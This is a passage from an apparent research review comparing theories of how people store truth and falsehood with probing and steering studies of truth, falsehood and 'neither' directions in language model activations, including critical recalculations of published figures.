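*Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) used a statistical model to estimate memory and guessing separately. The 208 participants each saw 60 claims about invented brands, such as "Gaton jam consists of fruits cooked directly without additives." A green thumbs-up badge marked claims that a consumer institute had found true, a red thumbs-down badge marked claims it had found false, and unchecked claims had no badge. One group saw 36 true claims and 12 false ones, the other saw 12 true and 36 false, and both saw 12 unchecked claims.

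This design allowed them to test a third theory, the expectation-violation account, which holds that people tag whatever surprises them. When most claims are true, people save effort by tagging only the false ones, as in the Spinozan account. When most claims are false, they save effort by assuming falsehood and tagging the true ones. The theory could therefore explain why earlier experiments had disagreed. It predicts better memory for "false" in the group that saw mostly true claims, and better memory for "true" in the other group. The Spinozan account predicts better memory for "false" in both groups, and the Cartesian account predicts no difference in either.

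In the memory test, people saw the 60 old claims mixed with 30 new ones. They said whether each was old or new, and for old ones whether it had been true, false or unchecked. The model assumes that an answer comes about in steps:

1. The person either recognises the claim or doesn't.
2. If they recognise it, they remember its label with probability d.
3. If they have forgotten the label, they guess that the institute had checked the claim with probability f, and then that the verdict was "true" with probability g.
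4. If they don't recognise the claim, they guess whether it is old, and if so, which label it had.

The estimates for recognised claims were:

| Group | d for "true" | d for "false" | d for "unchecked" | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true claims | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Mostly false claims | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Memory for "true" and "false" did not differ significantly within the groups (p = 0.321), but guessing differed greatly. People who had forgotten a verdict tended to guess "true" if most claims had been true, and "false" if most had been false.

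We can use these numbers to calculate the chance of a correct answer, which is d + (1 − d) × f × g for a recognised true claim. For a recognised false claim, g becomes 1 − g. This gives about 69 percent for true claims and 81 percent for false ones in the group that saw mostly false claims. Someone looking only at the answers would conclude that these people remembered falsehood much better than truth, although their estimated memory for "false" was slightly lower.

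The estimates for unchecked claims are an even bigger problem for the Spinozan account, because people remembered "true" about twice as well as "unchecked". If memory has no tag for truth, people should confuse claims that had a green badge with claims that had no badge. However, someone could remember the badge's green thumbs-up as a detail of the screen without having stored the claim as true.

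The comparison between "true" and "false" rules out a large asymmetry, but not a small one. Nadarevic and Bell had planned for a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 or more. Both groups remembered the less common label slightly better, by 0.04 in each case. The expectation-violation account predicts a difference in this direction, but one this small could easily be chance. People were clearly more likely to recognise a claim when its label had been unexpected.

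This experiment tests how people store a verdict when nothing distracts them. It doesn't show what happens in the first moments after they read a claim, so they might still accept it briefly at first. A 2019 study by Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder did use distraction. Antes and colleagues report that distraction impaired memory for both labels when the statements were trivia. With nonsense statements, it impaired memory only for "true", which is the opposite of what Gilbert found.

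The evidence therefore favours the Cartesian account of storage, though Nadarevic and Bell suggest that tagging is optional and that people tag a statement when it is useful to know whether it is true. For example, someone learning a language needs the correct translations and can forget the wrong ones, but someone who might otherwise write that Sydney is Australia's capital benefits from remembering that this is false.

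### Evidence from the brain

If rejecting a statement requires a separate system, brain damage might impair rejection and leave acceptance intact. Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2013) propose such a system in *Benefit of the doubt*, which they call false-tagging theory. They propose that people automatically believe any idea they represent, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tags an idea as false when something conflicts with it. They think people also use this tagging process to hold back actions and ignore distractions, so these tasks compete for it.

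Asp and colleagues showed people magazine advertisements that the US Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading. Patients with damage to the ventromedial (lower middle) prefrontal cortex believed the advertisements more than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere did. They were also more inclined to buy the products. This was true even when the advertisement included a disclaimer that contradicted the misleading claim. Differences in intelligence, memory and reading ability did not explain the result.

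This is good evidence that the region helps people doubt, but it doesn't show how. Doubting an advertisement involves thinking about what the seller wants, and patients with prefrontal damage often have trouble working out other people's intentions. Asp and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain earlier findings about how easily such patients are deceived. A Cartesian could also say that these patients are worse at evaluating claims, and that a persuasive advertisement gives them a reason to say "true".

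Brain scans of healthy people don't fit the theory neatly either. Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, scanned 15 Christians and 15 non-believers as they judged statements about religion and ordinary facts. The signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell below its baseline whether people judged a statement true or false, but it fell further when they judged it false. If this region attached "false" tags to statements, we might expect it to be more active during disbelief.

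In *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, Howlett and Paulus (2015) found a pattern closer to the Spinozan one. They scanned 14 adults as they responded to statements with "definitely", "possibly", "possibly not" or "not at all". No region was more active when people accepted a statement, but the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex was more active when they rejected one. This region also responds to conflict between possible answers, so its activity may not be specific to falsehood. People rejected only 36 percent of the statements, so the region may have been responding to the less common answer.

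Howlett and Paulus also found that certainty activated a separate network, whether people were certain that a statement was true or that it was false. A study that compares only confident belief with confident disbelief can't detect this network, because certainty is the same in both. Truth probes have a similar limitation when their training data contains only statements that the model can judge with confidence.

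This kind of scan can't settle whether acceptance comes first, because it measures blood flow, which takes several seconds to respond, while Gilbert's tone sounded less than a second after the label. Harris and colleagues found that people took longer to answer "false" than "true" (3.95 against 3.70 seconds), but as with judgements of sentences and pictures, this delay could occur without a separate rejection step.

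### What each account predicts for a probe

We can turn each account into a prediction about a language model by comparing true and false statements with neither statements, for which the model has no support either way. If we ignore noise, a probe trained on each pair of classes should have these AUROCs on new statements:

| Account | True against neither | False against neither | True against false |
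|---|---|---|---|
| Spinozan | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cartesian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expectation-violation, mostly true text | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Expectation-violation, mostly false text | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A Spinozan model has a signal for falsehood and no separate signal for truth. It represents a statement it has no reason to doubt in the same way as one it has good reason to believe. A Cartesian model has signals for both, and a blank state for statements it has not judged. An ordinary truth probe corresponds to the last column, where the accounts do not differ, so its accuracy can't help us choose between them.

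The Spinozan and Cartesian accounts also predict different effects of damage. If we could switch off the components that write the verdict into a Spinozan model's activations, its activations for false statements would become like those for true ones, and its activations for true statements wouldn't change. In a Cartesian model, both would move towards the blank state. This is the equivalent of Gilbert's interruption, but we can examine the activations directly and don't have to ask the model to guess.

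Most truth probes use facts that a model learned in training, whereas most of the memory experiments used new statements with labels. For a closer comparison, researchers could put invented claims in a model's prompt, each followed by "true", "false" or no verdict, and probe the model's activations when each claim comes up again. The probe would have to work however the verdict is expressed, or it might detect only the word "true" or "false".

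Neither account determines whether the signals lie along one direction. A Cartesian model could put true statements at one end of a line, false ones at the other and blank ones in the middle, or it could use a separate direction for each tag. A Spinozan model could also use a single line, with false statements at one end and everything else at the other. We can learn from the experiments on people which states to look for in a model, but not how the model arranges them.

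## Do models have separate directions for true, false and unknown?

To test whether a model represents falsehood separately from truth, researchers need statements that the model has no reason to accept or reject. These are hard to find because outsiders rarely know what text a model learned from. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoided this problem by writing their "neither" statements about cities, drugs and words they had invented.

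They conclude that language models have a third state besides true and false, and that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not opposites. The evidence for a third state is good, although the state may be narrower than the name "neither" suggests. The angle between the two directions is weak evidence that models encode falsehood in a special way, because a model that treated truth and falsehood as mirror images could produce the same angle.

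### Cities that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define true, false and neither by how much support a model has for a statement and for its negation. They set the thresholds above one half, so a model with coherent probabilities can't count a statement as both true and false. They can't measure this support directly, so they label real statements according to the facts and assume that a model has no support either way for statements about invented things.

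| Dataset | Example of a true statement | Statements | Share that are neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | The city of Surat is located in India. | 7,252 | 24% |
| Medical Indications | Pentobarbital is indicated for the treatment of insomnia. | 6,903 | 14% |
| Word Definitions | Hoagy is a synonym of an Italian sandwich. | 8,500 | 41% |

About half of the statements in each dataset contain "not".

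To invent city names, they broke real ones into runs of three letters and counted how often each run followed another. A program then generated 500 new names with the same letter patterns. They removed any that turned up in a database of real places or in a Google search, which left 219. They paired the invented cities with invented countries at random, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago."

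The study tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven were base models and nine were chat models, two of which had been trained further on medical text.

### One probe for each answer

Their method, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the rest. Most truth probes use only the last token, but sAwMIL uses all of them, in case the signal is stronger at an earlier one. This makes training harder because a label such as "true" applies to the whole statement, not to each token. For example, "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until the word "Latvia".

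The "is true" probe comes from four steps:

1. Split each statement into an opening ("The city of Riga is in") and a completing part ("Latvia.").
2. Train a first linear classifier that treats every token of a false or neither statement as a negative example. For a true statement, assume only that at least one token is positive.
3. Use this classifier to score every token in the true statements. Tokens that score highly and belong to the completing part become positive examples. All the others become negative examples.
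4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens. Its weights are the "is true" direction.

Repeating these steps with false or "neither" statements in place of the true ones gives an "is false" and an "is neither" direction. The third step also allows for facts the model never learned, by treating a true statement as a negative example for the "is true" probe if none of its tokens scores highly.

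Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then combine the three probes and calibrate them on statements they had set aside. For each new statement, the combined probe keeps every label that passes a cutoff, which they choose so that the correct label is kept at least 90 percent of the time. If exactly one label remains, the probe gives it as the answer, and otherwise it abstains.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Without the option to abstain, the three-way probe had an average MCC of 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medical statements and 0.87 on words. It also worked on topics it was not trained on. Probes trained on words scored 0.90 on cities, though probes trained on cities scored only 0.63 on words.

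### Where a two-way probe puts an invented city

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether ordinary two-class probes could identify neither statements. They trained these probes on only true and false statements, then used a similar calibration to let them leave some statements unclassified. When the two classes are well separated, a probe leaves statements unclassified if their scores fall in the gap between the classes. If statements about invented cities lay halfway along the truth axis, most of their scores would fall in this gap.

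Instead, the probes confidently labelled most of the statements about invented cities true or false. These are the percentages for four models, with each probe at its own best layer. TTPD is the probe from *Truth is Universal* that accounts for polarity.

| Model | Difference of means: "true" | Difference of means: "false" | TTPD: "true" | TTPD: "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66 | 17 | 2 | 98 |
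| Gemma-7B | 4 | 79 | 3 | 95 |
| Gemma-7B, chat version | 32 | 54 | 90 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, chat version | 38 | 59 | 39 | 54 |

The classification of statements about invented cities depended on both the model and the probe. In Llama-3-8B, one probe labelled most of them true and the other labelled nearly all of them false. TTPD labelled all of them false in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, but 98 percent of them true in the chat version.

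These mixed results are hard to reconcile with a general default toward either true or false. Statements about invented cities should look true if models accept whatever they have no reason to doubt, as in the Spinozan account, and false if models treat everything unsupported as false. The results make more sense if the representations of these statements lie away from the line that runs from true statements to false ones. Training a probe on those two classes doesn't determine how it scores points off that line, so a slight tilt in the probe's direction could make it score nearly all the invented cities as true, or nearly all as false.

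Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the errors as a sign that two-class probes rely on spurious cues. But even a good truth probe has no information about a class missing from its training data. Another of their examples is better evidence. A difference-of-means probe scored a false statement 0.39 at its full stop, which counts as false, but 0.95 at a question mark later in the text.

### Asking the models directly

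Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also put each statement to the models as a multiple-choice question. The options covered correct, incorrect and neither, plus two nonsensical answers to detect models that were not following instructions.

The models did much worse on these questions than the three-way probe did on their activations. The best model, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, had an MCC of 0.82 on cities but only 0.35 on words. The base version of Mistral-7B scored 0 on cities. Small changes to the wording or option order sometimes affected the results considerably.

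Models tended to overuse one label, and the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B overused "false". This bias is in the criterion for answering, so it doesn't show that the model represents truth less well than falsehood. "Incorrect" is also a defensible answer to a claim about Staakess if it means only that the model has no grounds to accept the claim.

### How opposite are the two directions?

The cosine similarity between the "is true" and "is false" directions was above −1, the value for exact opposites. It was closer to zero for sAwMIL than for a simpler three-way probe that used only the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that models encode true and false as related concepts rather than opposites.

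They support this with two further measures. The first is rank, the number of independent directions in a set. "Is true" and "is false" together had rank 2 for both kinds of probe. This is uninformative, because any two directions have rank 2 unless they are perfectly parallel, and sampling noise alone would prevent that in two separately trained probes.

The second measure, effective rank, varies continuously between 1 and 2 for a pair of directions. It averaged 1.73 for the last-token probe and 1.93 for sAwMIL. We need to know what angle between the directions corresponds to 1.93 before we can interpret it as nearly two full dimensions.

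The usual definition starts from the singular values, which measure how far a set of directions extends along each of several perpendicular axes. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these values after we scale them to add up to 1. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). If c is −0.5, the calculation is:

- singular values: 0.707 and 1.225
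- as shares of their total: 0.366 and 0.634
- entropy: −0.366 ln 0.366 − 0.634 ln 0.634 = 0.657
- effective rank: e^0.657 = 1.93

If Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used this definition, sAwMIL's effective rank corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −0.5, and the last-token probe's to about −0.82. The scale is also very compressed, so two directions with a cosine similarity of −0.95, which most people would call opposite, still have an effective rank of about 1.5.

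Difference-of-means probes would also have a cosine similarity of −0.5 if the true, false and neither averages formed an equilateral triangle, in which truth and falsehood are mirror images.

The match with the triangle is only suggestive, because the angle also depends on the share of neither statements in each dataset. If that share is s, and true and false statements are equally common, an equilateral triangle gives a cosine similarity of (3s² − 1)/(3s² + 1). The same triangle would give about −0.88 with the mix in the medical dataset, −0.70 with cities and −0.33 with words. These values are rough guides, because the formula assumes that each direction is a difference of means, and the study's probes are not. But they show that the angle could differ greatly between datasets even if the model arranged the three classes identically in each.

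Noise also makes the angle harder to interpret. Because each activation contains thousands of numbers, even two "is true" probes trained on different halves of the data would not have a cosine similarity of 1. We could measure how far below 1 their similarity falls to estimate how much of the gap between −0.5 and −1 is due to noise.

### A signal for "the claim is complete"

The way sAwMIL defines "everything else" could also make the two directions less opposite. The negative examples for both the "is true" and "is false" probes include early tokens such as "The city of Riga is in", so each probe has to tell completed claims from unfinished ones, as well as telling its own class from the others.

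Suppose that true statements, false statements and statements that are neither all lie on a single line, with the last group in the middle, and that the model has a separate signal for whether a claim is complete. The "is true" direction might then be (1, u) and the "is false" direction (−1, u), where u is the completeness signal they share. Their cosine similarity would be (u² − 1)/(u² + 1), which reaches −0.5 when u is about 0.58, or a little over half the size of the part that concerns truth. This can happen even though falsehood is exactly the reverse of truth in this example and the statements that are neither lie on the same line.

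This could explain why sAwMIL's directions are less opposite than those of the last-token probe, which is never given an unfinished claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that the better probe finds more accurate directions, but the two probes are also trained to make different distinctions. To separate these explanations, researchers could find the direction that distinguishes early tokens from those that complete a claim, remove it from the activations and measure the angle between sAwMIL's directions again.

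### A more direct test for asymmetry

The probe's mistakes are more informative than the angles between its directions. If a model marked only true statements or only false ones, the probe would often confuse the unmarked class with statements that are neither true nor false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report how the three-way probe labelled each class in each model. Averaging over the 16 models gives these percentages:

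| Dataset | True labelled "true" | False labelled "false" | Neither labelled "neither" | True labelled "neither" | False labelled "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 85 | 85 | over 99 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Medical Indications | 75 | 76 | 98 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Word Definitions | 83 | 85 | 97 | 2 | 1 |

The probe recognised true and false statements about equally well, and rarely classified them as neither true nor false. Most of its failures were abstentions or confusions between true and false. These results count against both a model that marks only falsehood and one that marks only truth, and they fit the three-state Cartesian account.

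However, the "neither" statements may be too easy to recognise for this to be a sensitive test. If the probe can identify them by their invented names, it will separate them equally well from true and false statements, regardless of how the model represents truth. The probe also makes so few mistakes that a difference would be hard to detect.

### Unknown, or just unfamiliar?

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, the same group later looked at familiarity directly, estimating it from the probability that a model assigned to the final words of each statement (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025). On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false statements, statements from fiction (such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean), and statements with invented names.

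A probe that detected only this kind of familiarity would put false statements between true statements and "neither" statements, so it should confuse false statements with "neither" statements more often than it confuses true statements with them. That did not happen, so the third state is probably not just a low probability for the last word. It could still be a signal that the model doesn't recognise a name, which is separate from whether it can judge the claim.

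One of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's examples also suggests that the state is narrower than "neither true nor false". They ran their three probes on a sentence that makes no factual claim, and the "is neither" probe did not respond. This makes sense because every positive example in its training was a completed claim about invented things, but it means the probe does not detect every sentence that lacks a truth value.

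A better test would separate the effect of an unfamiliar name from the effect of missing knowledge. Researchers could state in the prompt that Staakess is in Soldovadago, then repeat the sentence and probe the repetition. The name would still be almost as strange, but the prompt would now give the model evidence for the claim. If the "is neither" signal remained, the probe would be detecting the name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing with facts from after a model's training, which could pair familiar names with claims the model hasn't learned.

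For now, we can say that these models represent claims about unknown things differently from claims they can judge, and that a two-class probe misses this difference. The difference may matter more for detecting errors than the angle between the truth and falsehood directions. For example, a model guessing the population of a small town may represent its guess as unknown, but a two-class probe could label it true with high confidence.

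### Steering with one direction only

A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. To rule this out, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered the models with four directions and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. They scaled the results so that they could compare them across the 48 combinations of model and dataset. At the stronger of two doses, they found:

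| Direction | Average effect | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| "Is true", last-token probe | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| "Is true", sAwMIL | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

The "is true" direction from sAwMIL clearly has more influence than one from a plain difference of means. But TTPD does almost as well, and its 95 percent confidence interval (0.332 to 0.491) overlaps heavily with sAwMIL's (0.357 to 0.520). TTPD learned its direction without "neither" statements or a separate probe for falsehood. The steering results therefore give little reason to think a model uses three directions rather than one.

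Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad left out the "is false" direction, but it could still have an effect of its own. If it were the reverse of "is true" plus a part unrelated to truth, adding it should have much the same effect as subtracting "is true". If the model used it separately, the two interventions should change different things.

Their measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction gets the same score whether adding it makes the correct ending more or less likely. A high score can show that a direction affects the output, but not that it works as a signal for truth.

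### How firmly does a model hold a true statement?

Dies and colleagues also tested what happens to true statements when statements that are neither true nor false start to count as true. They ran the test in two ways on 21 open models, using both invented and fictional statements.

In the first experiment, they relabelled some "neither" statements as "true", retrained the probe and counted how many true statements it no longer recognised as true. The losses were below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for medical statements and 8 percent for words. In the second, they put 100 "neither" statements in front of a question about a true statement. With invented cities, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted. With fictional cities, the figure was 17 to 27 percent, depending on which fictional statements they used.

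The two tests are too different to show that the models have stable representations despite their unstable answers. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model's activations, but adding 100 strange sentences to a prompt can. A fair comparison would apply the original probe to the activations the model produces after reading those sentences.

The small losses in the first test are also weak evidence of how the model arranges the three classes. When the "neither" statements are grouped with the true ones, a probe can shift its boundary towards the false statements and still keep nearly all the true ones on the correct side. It could do this whether the "neither" statements lie midway along a single axis or off to one side.

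In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) treat the three labels as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. They measure how stable a belief remains alongside everything else the model doesn't reject. For example, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable than its belief about Paris.

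To measure this, they probe sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is something the model believes and x is any statement it believes or has suspended judgement on. The stability of P is the share of these sentences in which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold. They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" for any statement that the probe classifies as a belief. With three labels, the threshold can be as low as one third, whereas the original definition of true requires "more than one half".

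In 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, stability averaged about 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medical statements and 0.74 for words. The researchers then repeatedly challenged the models' answers in conversation. Among beliefs that the probe rated equally probable, the less stable ones shifted more in 83 percent of model-topic combinations. This is evidence that the three-way probe's scores are related to how models behave, including models much larger than those in the original study.

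But stability, as they define it, applies only to beliefs. The retraction test likewise counted only true statements, and the steering test used only directions for truth. An equivalent test for falsehood would take statements the model rejects and measure how often it still rejects them when it also considers other claims. If rejections turned out to be more fragile than equally strong beliefs, that asymmetry could not come from the angle between two directions or from how many statements in a dataset are neither true nor false.

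## What is the evidence that a single axis is enough?

A model can have a separate state for claims it hasn't learned to be true or false and still represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one axis. For facts that a model has learned, there is good evidence that one direction is enough to tell true statements from false ones. Moving activations along such a direction changes whether the model classifies a statement as true or false, and adding further directions improves the separation only slightly, if at all. However, a model with a separate signal for falsehood could produce the same results.

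### Making a model treat false statements as true

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether moving activations along a truth direction changes a model's judgement. They used the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Each prompt contained a false and a true claim about the meaning of a Spanish word, each followed by the correct verdict, "FALSE" or "TRUE". The model then had to judge a third claim.

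They first looked for activations that affect the model's verdict. They took a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto. In the 13B model, the verdict shifted towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the claim or at the end of the prompt. They chose to intervene at the end of the claim, on its last word and full stop, where the model could have summed up the whole statement.

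They added the truth direction to these activations for false claims and subtracted it for true claims. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

The outcome was a score, the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE". The effect of an intervention is the change in this score, divided by the normal gap between the scores of true and false claims. If the score is normally −0.8 for false claims and 0.8 for true ones, raising it from −0.8 to 0 is an effect of 0.5. An effect of 1 means that a false claim gets the score a true claim normally gets, or the reverse.

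| Statements used to find the direction | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Weighted sum | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Weighted sum | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
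| Cities and their negations | Label-free | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Weighted sum | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Weighted sum | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Label-free | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
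| Likely and unlikely text | Weighted sum | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These results strongly support the single-axis view. A direction found from statements about cities could almost reverse the 13B model's true-or-false answers about Spanish words, with effects of 0.85 and 0.97. For comparison, the last two rows show directions that separate text ending in a probable word from text ending in an improbable one.

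The difference-of-means directions had much larger effects in the 13B model, but the steps along them were also larger. Under the scaling rule, a weighted-sum probe's step can be at most as long as the distance between the true and false averages, and it is usually shorter.

### Is it easier to make a true statement false?

Making the models treat true claims as false worked better than making them treat false claims as true in 19 of the 20 comparisons that used truth probes. The average effects were 0.52 versus 0.38 in the 13B model, and 0.98 versus 0.62 in the 70B model. The comparisons all share two models and one set of test claims, so they are far from independent.

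A single axis can produce this pattern if the model leans towards answering "FALSE". Suppose that position on the axis sets the log-odds of "TRUE", and that the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 73 percent for true claims and 5 percent for false ones. The midpoint in log-odds corresponds to 27 percent. A push that covers half the distance raises false claims from 5 to 27 percent, an effect of about 0.32 of the gap between the two starting probabilities. An equal push in the opposite direction lowers true claims from 73 to 27 percent, an effect of about 0.68. The second effect is twice the first because of the model's lean towards "FALSE".

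The table contains evidence that this is not the whole explanation. In the 70B model, the difference-of-means direction from "larger than" had an effect of 0.67 on false claims and 1.01 on true ones, while the direction from likely text had effects of 0.68 and 0.27. Both were tested with the same prompts and claims, so any lean towards "FALSE" was the same. If each direction only moved activations a fixed distance along one axis, two directions with equal effects on false claims would also have equal effects on true ones. At least one of these directions must therefore do something more, though it may be the one from likely text, which is not considered a truth direction. Repeating the experiment at several strengths, and with random directions of the same length, would help show whether the truth directions themselves affect true and false claims unequally.

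A newer experiment found no such asymmetry. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-7B as it answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The model normally got 56 percent wrong. Adding a direction for correct answers lowered this to 52 percent, and subtracting it raised it to 61 percent. The 617 questions are too few to distinguish a change of four points from one of five. Random directions had almost no effect.

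These effects are much smaller than those on verdicts, perhaps because the model had to write an answer rather than choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that pushing small models either way along a correctness direction had similar effects, which depended on the size of the push. The paper's explanation is that answering correctly takes a specific fact, which a direction can't supply.

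A direction can control a model's verdicts on one kind of statement without being a general truth direction. *How High Is 0.6?* lists the published accuracy of the 13B model's "larger than" probe on "smaller than" statements as 7 percent, so its labels were almost completely reversed. Yet intervening along the same direction had effects of 0.71 and 0.79 on claims about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark tested their interventions only on affirmative translation claims, so their results don't show whether one direction controls the verdict on every kind of statement.

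### Seven attempts to find something better

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini tried to refute the claim that truth lies along a single axis. The axis was the direction along which activations differed most within pairs of true and false affirmative sentences. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this axis separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model knew.

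Vicidomini then looked for any other measurement that would separate the classes better:

| What might separate true from false | AUROC | Single axis |
|---|---|---|
| Angle in the plane of the two main directions, known facts | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Position on the axis at every layer, known facts | 0.923 | 0.938 |
| Position and distance from zero at every layer, harder facts | 0.642 | 0.627 |
| A separate probe at each layer, harder facts | 0.646 | 0.627 |
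| Raw angle, two datasets | 0.504 and 0.584 | 0.795 and 0.656 |
| Distance from zero, two datasets | 0.560 and 0.558 | 0.795 and 0.656 |
| Separate clusters in three dimensions | none found | |

On known facts, no alternative outperformed the single axis. On harder facts, using every layer helped slightly, but the gains of 0.015 and 0.019 are no larger than the typical sampling error for a dataset of that size. The separation rose smoothly to a peak at layer 16 of 28, with no sign that different groups of layers had different functions.

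Cho and colleagues found nearly the same in larger models. Across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, one dimension gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA. Using the best number of dimensions, between two and eight, added 0.02 to 0.07. Adding more dimensions made the result worse.

They also compared linear probes with classifiers based on distance, which could detect a class of false statements that surrounds the true ones. The two kinds differed by at most 0.02. But they made this comparison after keeping only the directions most related to the label. That step would have discarded any direction along which true and false statements had the same average but different spreads, so the comparison provides little evidence about differences in spread elsewhere in the activations.

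Even without this problem, finding that one dimension is enough would not show that the model has only one signal. Belnap's scheme has separate records for "told true" and "told false", but true and false statements always differ by (1, −1), so a single axis separates them perfectly and a second adds nothing. A single axis is also enough for a model that marks only falsehood, with true statements at 0 and false ones at 1. Either kind of model would pass all seven of Vicidomini's tests.

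### Do true and false signals grow equally?

Comparing how far true and false statements each move from a neutral point would be more informative. If a model marked only falsehood, false statements would move away from that point and true ones would stay near it. On the harder facts, Vicidomini found that the average distance from zero grew across layers from 2.83 to 5.91 for true statements and from 2.65 to 5.86 for false ones, so both moved away from zero by similar amounts.

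Equal growth is evidence for symmetry, and against a separate falsehood signal, only if the zero point comes from statements that the model represents as neither true nor false. With only two classes, the natural zero point is midway between their averages, so both averages are equally far from it whatever the model does.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compares the activations for correct and incorrect answers with a third point, the activation for the question before any answer. Marín added a correct or an incorrect one-word answer to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the average distances that correct and incorrect answers moved the activation differed by less than 6 percent. In the middle layers, the two movements had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.80, so they were far from opposite.

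This angle is not evidence against a single axis, because both movements include the effect of adding any answer, true or false, much as sAwMIL's two directions may share a signal for a completed claim. Each movement could combine this shared part with a part that depends on truth, and the two truth-dependent parts could be exactly opposite and at right angles to the shared part. A cosine similarity of 0.65 would then mean that each truth-dependent part is 46 percent as long as the shared part, and 0.80 would mean 33 percent.

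We would expect the equal distances from mirror images, but perhaps also from any two plausible words. Marín says the most important missing control is a comparison with an unrelated word. The measurements also came from the answer word itself, so they combine the effects of whether the answer is true and which word it is.

Vicidomini's study also found that, in most models, the feed-forward layers just after the layer where truth is easiest to read narrow the gap between true and false statements. Compared with what these layers add for false statements, what they add for true ones points towards "false". This could be mistaken for a falsehood signal, but it doesn't mark either class. Removing the part of this addition that lay along the axis improved AUROC by 0.014 on average, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

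### When the model does not know the fact

To estimate how much a model knew, Vicidomini had it complete 200 statements from CounterFact, a dataset that includes obscure facts such as the native language of minor historical figures. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 32 percent correctly. The single axis did worse on this material, and a linear probe trained on the full activations did better than the axis:

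| Dataset | Single axis | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

A full linear probe also scores statements along a single direction, so its advantage shows that there was a better direction than the one the pair differences gave. It doesn't support Vicidomini's conclusion that truth takes up more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts.

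Lack of knowledge also hardly changes the gap. Most of the increase comes from mixing two datasets, which means one direction has to fit different kinds of statement. Vicidomini reports that, across 14 models, the gap shrinks within each family as knowledge increases, but the published figures include exceptions. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B scored slightly lower on knowledge than the base version (34 versus 36 percent) but had a far smaller gap (0.007 versus 0.098). The Granite model with the higher knowledge score also had a slightly larger gap.

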